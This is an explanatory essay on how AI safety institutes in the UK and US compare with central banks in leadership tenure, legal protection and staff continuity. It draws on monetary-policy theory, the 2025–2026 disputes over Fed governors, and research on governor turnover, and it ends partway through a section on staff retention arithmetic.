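# Leadership tenure and staff continuity in AI safety institutes, compared with central banks

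## What AI safety institutes and central banks do, and what it means for a commitment to last

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to license or ban them. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Both countries have since changed their governing party, and both institutes have changed their names. Central banks, the public bodies that manage a country's money, have operated through changes of government for much longer. Their governors serve fixed terms set by law, and permanent staff continue the work from one governor to the next. Institute directors have no fixed terms, and much of the technical staff comes from the AI industry. The comparison is relevant to how far a stable technical staff can maintain an institute's commitments when the politicians above it change.

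### Central banks and the pull of cheap money

A central bank issues a country's currency, lends to commercial banks during a panic and sets the short-term interest rate, which affects the cost of mortgages and business loans. When the bank raises the rate, households and firms borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A cut does the reverse, but spending and hiring tend to pick up first, and prices follow, often a year or more later. A minister who controlled the rate could therefore cut it to raise employment before an election and leave the higher inflation until afterwards.

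The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the general form of this difficulty in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Economists call it the time-inconsistency problem: the plan that is best to announce stops being the best one to carry out when the moment comes, even if nothing unforeseen has happened in between. In two lines:

- In January the government promises zero inflation, and workers sign wage deals for the year on that footing.
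- In June, with wages already fixed, a burst of inflation would make labor cheaper and raise employment, so the government breaks its promise.

Workers expect the inflation in June, so they ask for higher wages in January. Robert Barro and David Gordon modeled this in 1983. In a simplified version, the government's score is b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2, where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, and b is the value the government puts on the extra jobs that surprise inflation brings. The squared term is the harm that inflation does. With b set at 4, the scores are as follows.

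| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| People expected 0% | 0 | +8 |
| People expected 4% | −16 | −8 |

In either row, the government does better with 4 percent inflation. (In general, its best choice is π = b, whatever people expect.) People know this, so they expect 4 percent, and the country ends up at −8, with higher inflation but no extra jobs. Everyone would prefer the 0 in the top left corner, but the government can only get there if people believe it won't choose the +8 beside it. A promise does little to convince them, because the government that makes it in January can break it in June.

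The usual solution is to let people who do not face election set the interest rate, and to make it hard for ministers to take that power back. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in the 1990s that the problem does not arise in practice, because central bankers do not try to push employment above the level the economy can sustain. Bennett McCallum's 1995 objection is more serious for anyone who wants to copy the solution. He argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that delegates can also change the law, put pressure on the governor or appoint a friend, and is as tempted to do so as it was before. On that view, delegation protects very little unless ministers find it hard to reverse.

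### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute works more like a test laboratory than a bank. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. They give the institute access to a model, if possible before its public release. Staff then test whether they can get the model to do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. They report their findings to the company and other parts of government, and sometimes publish them.

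The US center, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026. CAISI said then that developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do, not only how well they refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By its own count, the center had done more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on models still unreleased. Because the agreements also cover assessment after release, that figure is not the number of models it saw before the public did.

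The UK's AI Security Institute does a wider range of work. It tests models for risks to national security and public safety, and it also works on safeguards and on methods for keeping AI systems under human control. In one published study, its staff compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading companies' closed models on cyber tasks. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

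The US center for AI safety relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies, not on a power to compel them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with US car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. According to the Financial Express, the center works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. These are most of the American frontier developers, but any of them could presumably decide that its next model is too sensitive to share or the timetable too tight. An institute therefore needs the continuing goodwill of both its government and the companies it tests, whereas a central bank can set interest rates without commercial banks' consent.

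A version of the January and June problem arises here too. Before any test, a government gains from having a tester whose results people believe. After a test has gone badly for a company that ministers want to see succeed, the government may gain more from delaying the results or softening their wording. The parallel is loose, because no wage bargain depends on what the institute says, and officials sometimes have a good reason to withhold a finding. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, for example, could itself be dangerous. This makes interference harder to spot than a badly timed rate cut, since outsiders may not be able to tell whether a finding was withheld for safety or for political convenience.

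### Founding, legal form and names

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Two days later his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* credits the order with creating the institute, though strictly the order gave the Commerce Department a set of tasks and the department set up the institute to do them. The executive branch created the institute without a statute of its own.

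Donald Trump repealed Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. On June 3, 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center stayed within NIST and received six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of American and foreign systems, and resistance abroad to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's main role was more or less the same, although Lutnick's complaints of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security had sounded like a break.

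The current name goes back to a second Trump order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), of September 29, 2026. It is Executive Order 14434, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. In the full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. The order does not mention the center, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) rather than simply the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. Reuters used the new name by October 12, in a story that ran as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the change came within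 two weeks of the order. The exact day is unclear, and so is whether Lutnick signed anything of his own.

Very little else changed with the name. Trump's order does not require agencies to alter existing contracts, so it gave the center no reason to redo agreements it had signed as CAISI. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a general mention of NIST staff in place of the name of one NIST laboratory. Still, an order changing the vocabulary of the whole executive branch was enough to rename the center, which suggests that its legal footing is weaker than that of the Federal Reserve, whose name is in an act of Congress and could be changed only by another act.

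Like the US center, the UK institute has no founding statute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate legal body, so ministers can merge, shrink or close it by decision if they are willing to take the criticism. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in early November 2023, building on a Frontier AI Taskforce that had started work earlier that year. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. ABC News reported that the US center was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

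### Five commitments and how to test them

After a change of government, it is better to ask whether an institute has kept its commitments, meaning the things it undertook to keep doing. Asking whether it "survived" is too vague, since an institute can continue to exist after losing its purpose. Five commitments cover most of what outsiders rely on. Each needs a test that somebody can apply after political turnover, meaning a change of head of government, governing party or responsible minister.

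- Existence and budget: the commitment has survived if, a full budget year after the turnover, a public body still has the job of testing advanced AI models, and money for that job has not fallen after inflation. A new name is not a failure.
- Testing agreements: the companies that gave access to models before the turnover must still give it, ahead of release and on terms at least as wide. Signatures alone do not settle this. When CAISI announced its agreements of May 2026, it added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not set the old terms beside the new ones, so readers of the announcement cannot tell whether access grew or shrank.
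- Range of risks covered: compare the list of risks before and after. If one has gone and the institute's scientists have given no technical reason, the commitment has failed in part, and a new risk elsewhere on the list does not make up for it. Lutnick's statement of 2025 had the center focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The "such as" leaves room for others, which means that one has to look at what the center tests as well as at what its mandate allows.
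- Publication of results: the institute must still publish findings at roughly its earlier rate and level of detail, including findings that embarrass a domestic company. Delays for security reasons are compatible with this, if the report does eventually come out. The US center stopped publishing its research in 2026, so the test is not a hypothetical one.
- Freedom from direction over findings: the people who ran a test decide what it showed, and no minister, official or company can change or bury the conclusion.

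Freedom from direction is the hardest of these to check, because the evidence is in drafts and private conversations. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as who sees a report before publication and whether the institute ever announces anything its government does not want to hear. Ministers can reasonably decide which risks an institute should study, but they should not decide what it concludes. Similarly, the British finance minister sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it.

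### The organization, its people and its commitments

Three things can each outlast a change of government without the others: the organization, with its place in a ministry and its line in the budget; the people who do the work; and the commitments. They often last together, but an invented case shows how easily one can survive without the others.

Suppose a country's AI safety institute employs 80 people and publishes a report on every major model within a month of its release. No law requires this, but the first director promised it and the staff have always done it. After an election, a new minister keeps the institute's name, director and budget, and asks only that reports come to her office first. A year later, 78 of the 80 staff are still there. They have evaluated twelve models as carefully as ever and sent her twelve reports, but only two have been published, both about foreign companies.

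The organization chart and the payroll show almost perfect continuity, but the institute no longer keeps its promise to publish. Its freedom from direction is also badly weakened, since the minister now decides which findings the public sees. The staff were skilled and loyal, but they had no rule they could point to. An employee who objected could resign or leak, and either would have lost the institute a good evaluator without bringing back the reports.

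A commitment can also outlast the staff who carry it out. US law requires the Federal Reserve's board to send Congress a report on monetary policy twice a year. If every economist at the Fed left, the board would still have to submit the next report, though its quality might suffer.

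## How fixed terms protect central bank governors, and where the protection fails

The staff of that invented institute had no rule to point to when the minister held back their reports, whereas a central bank governor usually has several. The law sets the length of the governor's term, staggers colleagues' appointments, limits reappointment and restricts the grounds for dismissal. A minister who wants lower interest rates then has to wait for the term to run out. These rules have held in some countries and collapsed in others, and President Trump has been testing them in the United States since August 2025.

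### Four provisions and how three central banks combine them

A fixed term protects a governor only if it is long compared with a government's term. A four-year term that began with each new government would let that government choose its own governor. A governor with an eight-year term, in a country that votes every four or five years, will serve through at least one election without fear of losing the job.

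Staggered terms matter where a board votes on the interest rate. If all the members' terms ended on the same day, the government in office would pick the whole board. When the terms end years apart, each government picks a few members, who serve alongside those chosen by its predecessors.

A governor who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it, especially in the last year or two of the first. A single long term with no renewal removes that reason. But the country then loses good governors along with bad ones, and a governor who cannot stay may start thinking about their next employer.

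The other provisions do little unless the law allows removal only for cause. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that unless the law restricts removal, the end date of an officer's term is only "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". The FBI director, for example, has a ten-year term but no such protection, and Trump fired James Comey in the fourth year of Comey's term.

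The rules for the three central banks below come from section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, Article 283 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union with Article 11 of the European Central Bank's statute, and Schedule 1 of the Bank of England Act 1998. At the Federal Reserve (the Fed), "governor" means any of the seven board members, and the head is called the chair.

| | Federal Reserve governors | European Central Bank executive board | Bank of England governor |
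|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 14 years (4 as chair) | 8 years | 8 years |
| Renewal | None after a full term; a chair can have further terms as chair | None | None |
| Staggering | One of seven seats expires every two years | Six members with different end dates | Deputy governors serve separate five-year terms |
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | Heads of state or government, by qualified majority | The Crown, on ministers' advice |
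| Who can remove | President, "for cause" | EU Court of Justice, if the bank's own governing bodies apply | The Bank, if the chancellor consents |
| Grounds | Not defined in the act | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Long absence, bankruptcy, being unable or unfit to do the job |

The European rules are the strictest, because the politicians who appoint the European Central Bank's executive board have no part in removing its members. The heads of the euro area's national central banks are similarly protected by terms of at least five years and a right to challenge dismissal before the Court of Justice. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while it investigated him for bribery. The court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct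 to justify it.

In Britain a minister can veto the governor's dismissal but cannot start one. The governor's colleagues on the rate-setting committee are less secure. Four of the nine members are outsiders whom the chancellor, the finance minister, appoints to renewable three-year terms. The 1998 act also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances", a power that no government has used.

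The chair's position is the weakest part of the American design. The law applies the words "for cause" to the 14-year governorships, but the sentence that sets the chair's four-year term contains no rule on dismissal. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether a president could demote a chair to ordinary governor, and *Trump v. Cook* concerned only a governorship. A demoted chair would lose a good deal of influence but would keep a vote on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates and consists of the seven governors and five of the twelve regional reserve bank presidents.

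### Seven seats, fourteen years

The Fed's board has seven seats with 14-year terms, staggered so that one expires every two years, on January 31 of even-numbered years. A president who takes office in January 2025 therefore fills two of the seven, those that expire in 2026 and 2028. If re-elected, the same president would also fill those that expire in 2030 and 2032. The president's appointees would become a majority only with the fourth appointment, about a year before the president has to leave.

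Staggered terms limit a president's appointments only if governors stay. The term belongs to the seat, so someone who replaces a governor halfway through gets only the remaining years. The expiry dates stay the same, but the president makes an extra appointment. If governors stay s years on average, a seven-seat board has 7/s openings a year, or 28/s in a four-year presidency.

| Average stay | Seats to fill in four years |
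|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 |
| 10 years | 2.8 |
| 7 years | 4 |
| 5 years | 5.6 |

Because governors stay seven years on average, a president can name a majority of the board in one term, although some of these appointments are reappointments of governors who first finished someone else's term. Congress seems to have recognized the problem, since governors who leave early may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve system for two years, while those who serve a full term may do so at once. Even with this rule, few governors have stayed for 14 years.

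Part-terms can also lengthen a governor's time on the board, because someone who finishes another governor's term can then receive a full one. Alan Greenspan joined the board as chair in 1987 to finish another governor's term, received a full term in 1992 and left in 2006, after more than 18 years. Lisa Cook, the governor at the center of the recent disputes, joined in 2022 to serve the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. Joe Biden then nominated her for a full term, which runs to 2038.

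Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025 with about half a year left in her term, which let Trump fill her seat early. He appointed Stephen Miran, the head of his Council of Economic Advisers, who took unpaid leave from that post instead of resigning. At his first meeting, in September, Miran voted for a half-point cut in interest rates, while the other eleven members voted for a quarter-point cut. Staggered terms worked as intended here, because the president's adviser held only one of the committee's twelve votes.

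Another rule lets a governor whose term has ended stay until a successor arrives, which prevents empty seats on the board when the Senate is slow to confirm a replacement. It also let Miran keep voting for months after the term he took over from Kugler ended on January 31, 2026.

### How economists scored independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, is the best-known study of whether rules protecting governors affect inflation. It covers 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 and measures central banks' legal independence separately from their independence in practice.

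"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992) scores legal independence on 16 provisions of each central bank's statute, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most). Provisions on the governor's appointment, dismissal and term carry 20 percent of the total weight, who makes monetary policy 15 percent, the bank's objectives 15 percent, and limits on lending to the government 50 percent. A term of more than eight years scores 1, six to eight years 0.75, five years 0.5, and four years 0.25. A shorter term, or one at the appointer's discretion, scores 0. On this scale, the Fed chair's four-year term scores 0.25 and the European Central Bank president's eight-year term scores 0.75.

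Term length is one of four items about the governor, which equally share 20 percent of the total weight. Doubling a chair's term from four years to eight therefore raises the total score by 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a study finds that "legal independence" goes with lower inflation, it has mostly measured whether the bank may lend to the government and who decides on policy, so the finding is rather weak evidence about fixed terms.

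For practice they used the turnover rate:

turnover rate = changes of governor ÷ years observed

The United States changed its Fed chair eight times in the 57 years from 1970 to 2026, or 0.14 times a year. Turkey changed its central bank governor five times in the six years from 2019 to 2024, or 0.83 times a year. In the 1992 data, Iceland had the lowest rate, 0.03, or one change in about 33 years. Argentina had the highest, 0.93, and its governors lasted 13 months on average.

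The threshold comes from converting the turnover rate into average tenure. A rate of 0.25 changes a year means an average tenure of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 years, and a rate of 0.2 means 5 years, which is about how long governments last between elections. Above that range, the typical governor serves a shorter time than the typical government, and probably leaves at its wish. Below it, the rate is hard to interpret. A governor may last 20 years by resisting every finance minister or by obeying every one, and the three economists warned that a long tenure could mean either.

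Among industrial countries, those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. Turnover added no predictive power there because it varied little, with no industrial country averaging more than 0.2 changes of governor a year. In developing countries, prices rose faster where governors changed more often, but legal independence did not predict inflation. Several countries in the sample had respectable central bank laws and still had a new governor every other year. The usual interpretation is that a law is effective only where officials and courts would enforce it.

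Later work has supported the finding for richer countries, though the effect is somewhat smaller. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies. They found signs that journals had favored statistically significant results, but an effect remained after they corrected for this.

### Whether turnover causes inflation

The correlation between turnover and inflation in poorer countries may arise because high inflation gets governors sacked. If oil prices double and inflation reaches 40 percent, for example, the government might sack the governor to show that it is doing something. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found signs of causation in both directions. De Haan and Willem Kooi, in *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?* (2000), then found that the correlation across 82 developing countries in the 1980s disappeared when they excluded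 a few with very high inflation.

In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan examined whether inflation causes governors to leave office or turnover causes inflation. They collected governors' dates of office in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and estimated the chance that a governor would leave in a given year. That chance rose with inflation, political instability, elections and the share of the legal term already served. Once they accounted for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries. Their follow-up, *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), tested many economic and political variables in different combinations to see which results held when the other variables changed. The results for inflation and political instability did.

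This is strong evidence against using a country's turnover rate to measure its central bank's independence, but weaker evidence that sacking a governor is harmless. The rate counts a retirement at the end of a full term the same as a dismissal by text message, so the retirements could easily hide a real effect of the dismissals. The finding about the legal term shows that some of the turnover researchers had counted as political interference was just governors' terms ending on schedule.

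In *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995), Cukierman and Webb counted only the changes of governor that came within six months of a political transition. By this measure, central banks in developing countries were much more vulnerable than those in industrial ones. The measure is better than the overall turnover rate for judging whether governors stay on after a change of government, because it leaves out those who simply retire.

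In *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (2011), Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu studied changes of governor in 42 countries from 1972 to 2006. They noted whether each governor left before the legal term ended, and counted the successor as a government ally if he or she came from the executive branch. Inflation rose when a government replaced a governor early with an ally. Other changes of governor had no clear effect. If that is right, the harm comes from appointing an ally, and protecting governors from dismissal is useful mainly because it stops governments from replacing them early with allies.

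Turkey is a good test of both the turnover rate and the classification of governors as allies. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who opposed high interest rates, took over the appointment of the governor by decree in 2018 and dismissed three governors in under two years. The third, Naci Ağbal, had been Erdoğan's finance minister, so the 2011 study's method would class him as an ally. But he raised the main interest rate from 10.25 to 19 percent in about four months, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. His successor cut the rate repeatedly, and inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. In 2023 Erdoğan changed governors again, to let a new team raise rates steeply. The turnover rate counts the 2021 and 2023 changes the same way, although they moved policy in opposite directions. A successor's previous job is a better clue than the turnover rate, but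 it can also mislead, as in Ağbal's case.

Governments can also put pressure on a governor without removing them. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder used analysts' country reports to study 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. About 10 percent of the banks came under reported pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy, and inflation tended to be higher afterwards. For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and found 160 under Richard Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. He estimated that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 8 percent in the long run, with no lasting gain in output. That estimate depends heavily on one episode, in which Nixon wanted looser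 policy before the 1972 election and the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, was an old adviser of his. Burns had the same statutory protection as his successors, but Nixon could press him without needing to challenge it.

### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor before August 2025. On August 20, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Trump called for her resignation online within half an hour, and five days later he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause. Cook denied the charge and sued, saying the president wanted her out because of her votes on interest rates. A federal judge ordered that she stay in office during the case, and the government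 asked the Supreme Court to lift the order.

The court refused on June 29, 2026, by five votes to four. Roberts rejected three of the government's arguments, and thought that accepting any one of them would turn for-cause protection into employment at the president's will. The government had argued that judges may not review a president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counts as cause, and that even a wrongly fired governor must stay out of office until the lawsuit ends.

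He was less exact about what "cause" does mean. He set a "substantial threshold", judged by how serious the misconduct is and how it connects to the governor's duties. He reasoned that if any past slip were enough, governors would have that in mind when they voted. The district judge had gone further and held that only conduct in office can count, which would have ended the case in Cook's favor because the mortgages predated her appointment. The majority did not adopt that rule, so a president may still be able to remove a governor for something that happened before the appointment, if it is serious enough.

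The decision rests on procedure, because Trump had given Cook no proper notice and no chance to reply. The majority required only some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of letters might be enough. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the order does not stop the president from trying again to remove her.

The opinions make the Fed's independence look less fragile than the 5–4 vote does, because only one dissenter, Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the protection is unconstitutional. The other dissenters, Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, objected to settling so much at an early stage of the case. According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), Trump replied the same day that he had lost on "a strictly procedural basis" and promised "appropriate action immediately".

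### The same words in another statute

The court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter* that day, and there the protection failed. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On paper this is at least as strong as the Fed's rule, which doesn't define cause at all. Trump fired her anyway, and six justices held that he could. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the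 majority readily classed this work as executive.

The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of such commissions for 90 years. The Congressional Research Service concluded that members of dozens of them probably now serve at the president's pleasure, whatever their statutes say about cause. Their fixed terms now only limit how long they can serve.

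The court exempted the Fed on historical grounds. In Roberts's account, the Fed descends from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and placed mostly beyond the president's control. In an earlier case about fired agency heads, the court had already set the Fed apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the constitution's limits. She has a point, because the Fed also writes binding rules for banks, which looks like executive power by the majority's own test. Roberts noted that the court was not deciding whether Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers only loosely tied to monetary policy.

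The wording of a removal clause gives little idea of how well it will hold in an American court. Two officials held fixed terms under protective clauses, the same president fired them within months of each other, and the same court ruled on both cases on the same day. Only Cook kept her office, because of the justices' views on central banks.

### The second attempt, and Powell's seat

Trump soon tried the course that the footnote had left open. In August 2026 the White House told Cook that he was considering firing her, CBS News reported in *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. On October 7 he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations and recommend whether there was cause. The phrase has a precedent, cited in passing by Roberts, in the formal committee of inquiry that President William Howard Taft convened before firing two customs appraisers. The hearing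 is to take place behind closed doors and last no more than four hours, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026).

All three members work for Trump. They are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who heads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, acting head of the government's ethics office and Trump's choice for labor secretary. Hassett had already said there was cause to fire Cook, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case*, an opinion piece hostile to the president. Trump had complained to reporters that Cook was "an automatic no vote" on lower rates. That remark may matter in court because, under the majority's test, judges must decide whether the stated cause is real or a way to get a "more congenial" replacement.

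The committee first set its hearing for November 5, then moved it to December 14, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Meanwhile, Cook's lawyers and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to put her lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). In mid-November her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote that she would not attend and called the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) adds that officials had threatened to go ahead without her and hold her absence against her. Staying away is risky because the Supreme Court protected her on the ground that she had been given no chance to answer. Her lawyers will presumably argue that a hearing before people who have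 already made up their minds doesn't give her that chance. She was still a governor in late November 2026.

Trump's pressure on Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair until May 2026, came through a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department opened over cost overruns on two building renovations. The department closed the case once a Republican in the Senate had vowed to hold up the confirmation of Trump's choice for the next chair (WDIY, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job*, 2026). Powell's fixed term did not protect him from prosecutors. He was helped by the requirement that the Senate confirm the next chair, which one senator was willing to use as leverage.

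Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chair on May 22, taking over Miran's seat on the board, with a term that runs to 2040. Chairs normally leave the board when they are replaced, but Powell has apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor. His term as governor runs until January 2028. The last chair to stay on was Marriner Eccles, whom Harry Truman declined to reappoint in 1948. In 1951, the White House announced that the Fed had promised to keep rates low. Eccles, still a governor, gave the press the Fed's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise.

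Powell's decision makes sense given the makeup of the board. Trump chose three of the seven governors, Warsh in this term and Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller in his first. If Powell had resigned in May, Trump could have named a fourth and had a majority nearly two years before the scheduled end of a governor's term would give him one. Dismissing Cook would have the same effect. A majority would also have influence over the committee's other five seats, because the board approves the appointment of the regional presidents who fill them and can remove those presidents.

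Appointing a majority does not guarantee a president low interest rates. The German market digest *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on October 28, 2026, with Warsh as chair, the committee voted 10–2 to keep its rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. Both dissenters, including Cook, wanted to raise it. Trump had demanded cuts for well over a year and had by then installed his own chair, but the committee did not cut. Because inflation was a concern, any chair might have voted the same way, so the vote is only modest evidence that the protections worked. The digest lists the next decision for December 9, five days before the hearing that could lead to Cook's dismissal, and traders put the chance of an increase at about 93 percent.

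## How long-serving central bank staff carry policy from one governor to the next

The rules on terms and dismissal cover only a few people at the top of a central bank. The Fed has seven governors and about 24,000 other staff, most of them at the twelve regional reserve banks. Warsh is the fifth chair since 1987. From 1987 to 2018, only three people headed the division that prepares the Fed's economic forecast: Michael Prell, David Stockton and David Wilcox. They averaged about ten years in the job, and together they served under six presidents. All three were career staff, permanent employees hired on merit who stay when political leaders change.

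### From recruit to adviser

Central banks hire many of their economists straight from university. The Fed's board recruits them in the same yearly job market that universities use to hire new professors. Candidates present a piece of research to staff economists, who question them about it, and the White House has no part in the choice.

Recruits then have to learn things that no university teaches. The Fed's main model of the American economy, FRB/US, dates from 1996 and has hundreds of equations, but staff do not take their forecast directly from it. Specialists in housing, consumer spending or energy prices each estimate their own part, and coordinators combine the parts and send back those that are inconsistent. Someone who has followed retail sales for a decade knows how much the first figure tends to be revised and which months' figures are misleading. Much of this knowledge is not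 in any manual, so newcomers learn it by working with experienced colleagues.

The Federal Open Market Committee has held eight scheduled meetings a year for decades. Before each one, the staff send members a document called the Tealbook, with forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, projections under other assumptions, and draft decisions for the committee to choose from. An economist who stays ten years works through about eighty of these rounds and sees where most of the forecasts went wrong.

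A new governor therefore joins a cycle already under way. Stephen Miran took his oath on the morning his first meeting began, after the staff had sent out their forecast, but he had the same forecast and draft decisions as everyone else. Governors usually have more time to prepare, and the heads of the staff divisions brief them and do analyses at their request. A governor with little background in monetary policy can take part competently within a few weeks. Governors with strong opinions have to defend them against the staff's figures.

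Some staff eventually become policymakers after years of briefing them. Donald Kohn joined the Fed system in 1970, ran its monetary affairs division from 1987 to 2001, and then became a governor and later vice chair. Andrew Bailey joined the Bank of England in 1985 and became its governor in 2020, after four years running a financial regulator.

Some evidence suggests that this produces expertise. In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina Romer and David Romer compared the staff's past inflation forecasts with commercial ones. The staff's were so much better that someone with both would have done well to ignore the commercial ones. Later studies found that this lead had narrowed since the early 1990s. *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), also by the Romers, found that the committee members' own forecasts added almost nothing to the staff's.

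### Why people stay

The Federal Reserve Act lets the board set its employees' salaries outside the pay scales that cover most federal workers. Some senior staff earn more than the chair, whose salary Congress sets. Private finance jobs often pay more, but the gap is smaller than it would be on ordinary government pay. The Bank of England also sets its own pay, and its employees are not civil servants.

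The Fed covers its costs mainly from interest on the bonds it owns and passes what is left to the Treasury, so its funding does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. From late 2022 it paid out more interest than it earned for about three years, but it kept paying its staff without asking Congress for money, and recorded the shortfall to be made good from later profits. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, much of the federal government sent employees home or had them work unpaid for 43 days. The Fed kept operating, though with fewer official statistics because the agencies that collect them had closed.

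The Federal Reserve Act lets each reserve bank dismiss its employees "at pleasure", so their legal job security is weak. They are protected because a US president cannot dismiss them directly and would have to persuade the governors or a reserve bank to do it. The rules that keep governors in office therefore also protect staff, but a president who gained a compliant board could use it to remove them.

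Long service is common enough at the Fed that even its critics rely on people who have it. Economist Karen Dynan spent 17 years on the staff and later became the Treasury's chief economist. According to Reuters' *Who is on Fed chief Warsh's review taskforces?* (2026), Warsh chose her as one of the leaders of an outside review of the Fed's bond holdings.

### The arithmetic of retention

The share of staff who leave in a year is the exit rate, q. If it is the same every year and for everyone, then

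share of today's staff still there after t years = (1 − q)^t

average tenure = 1 ÷ q

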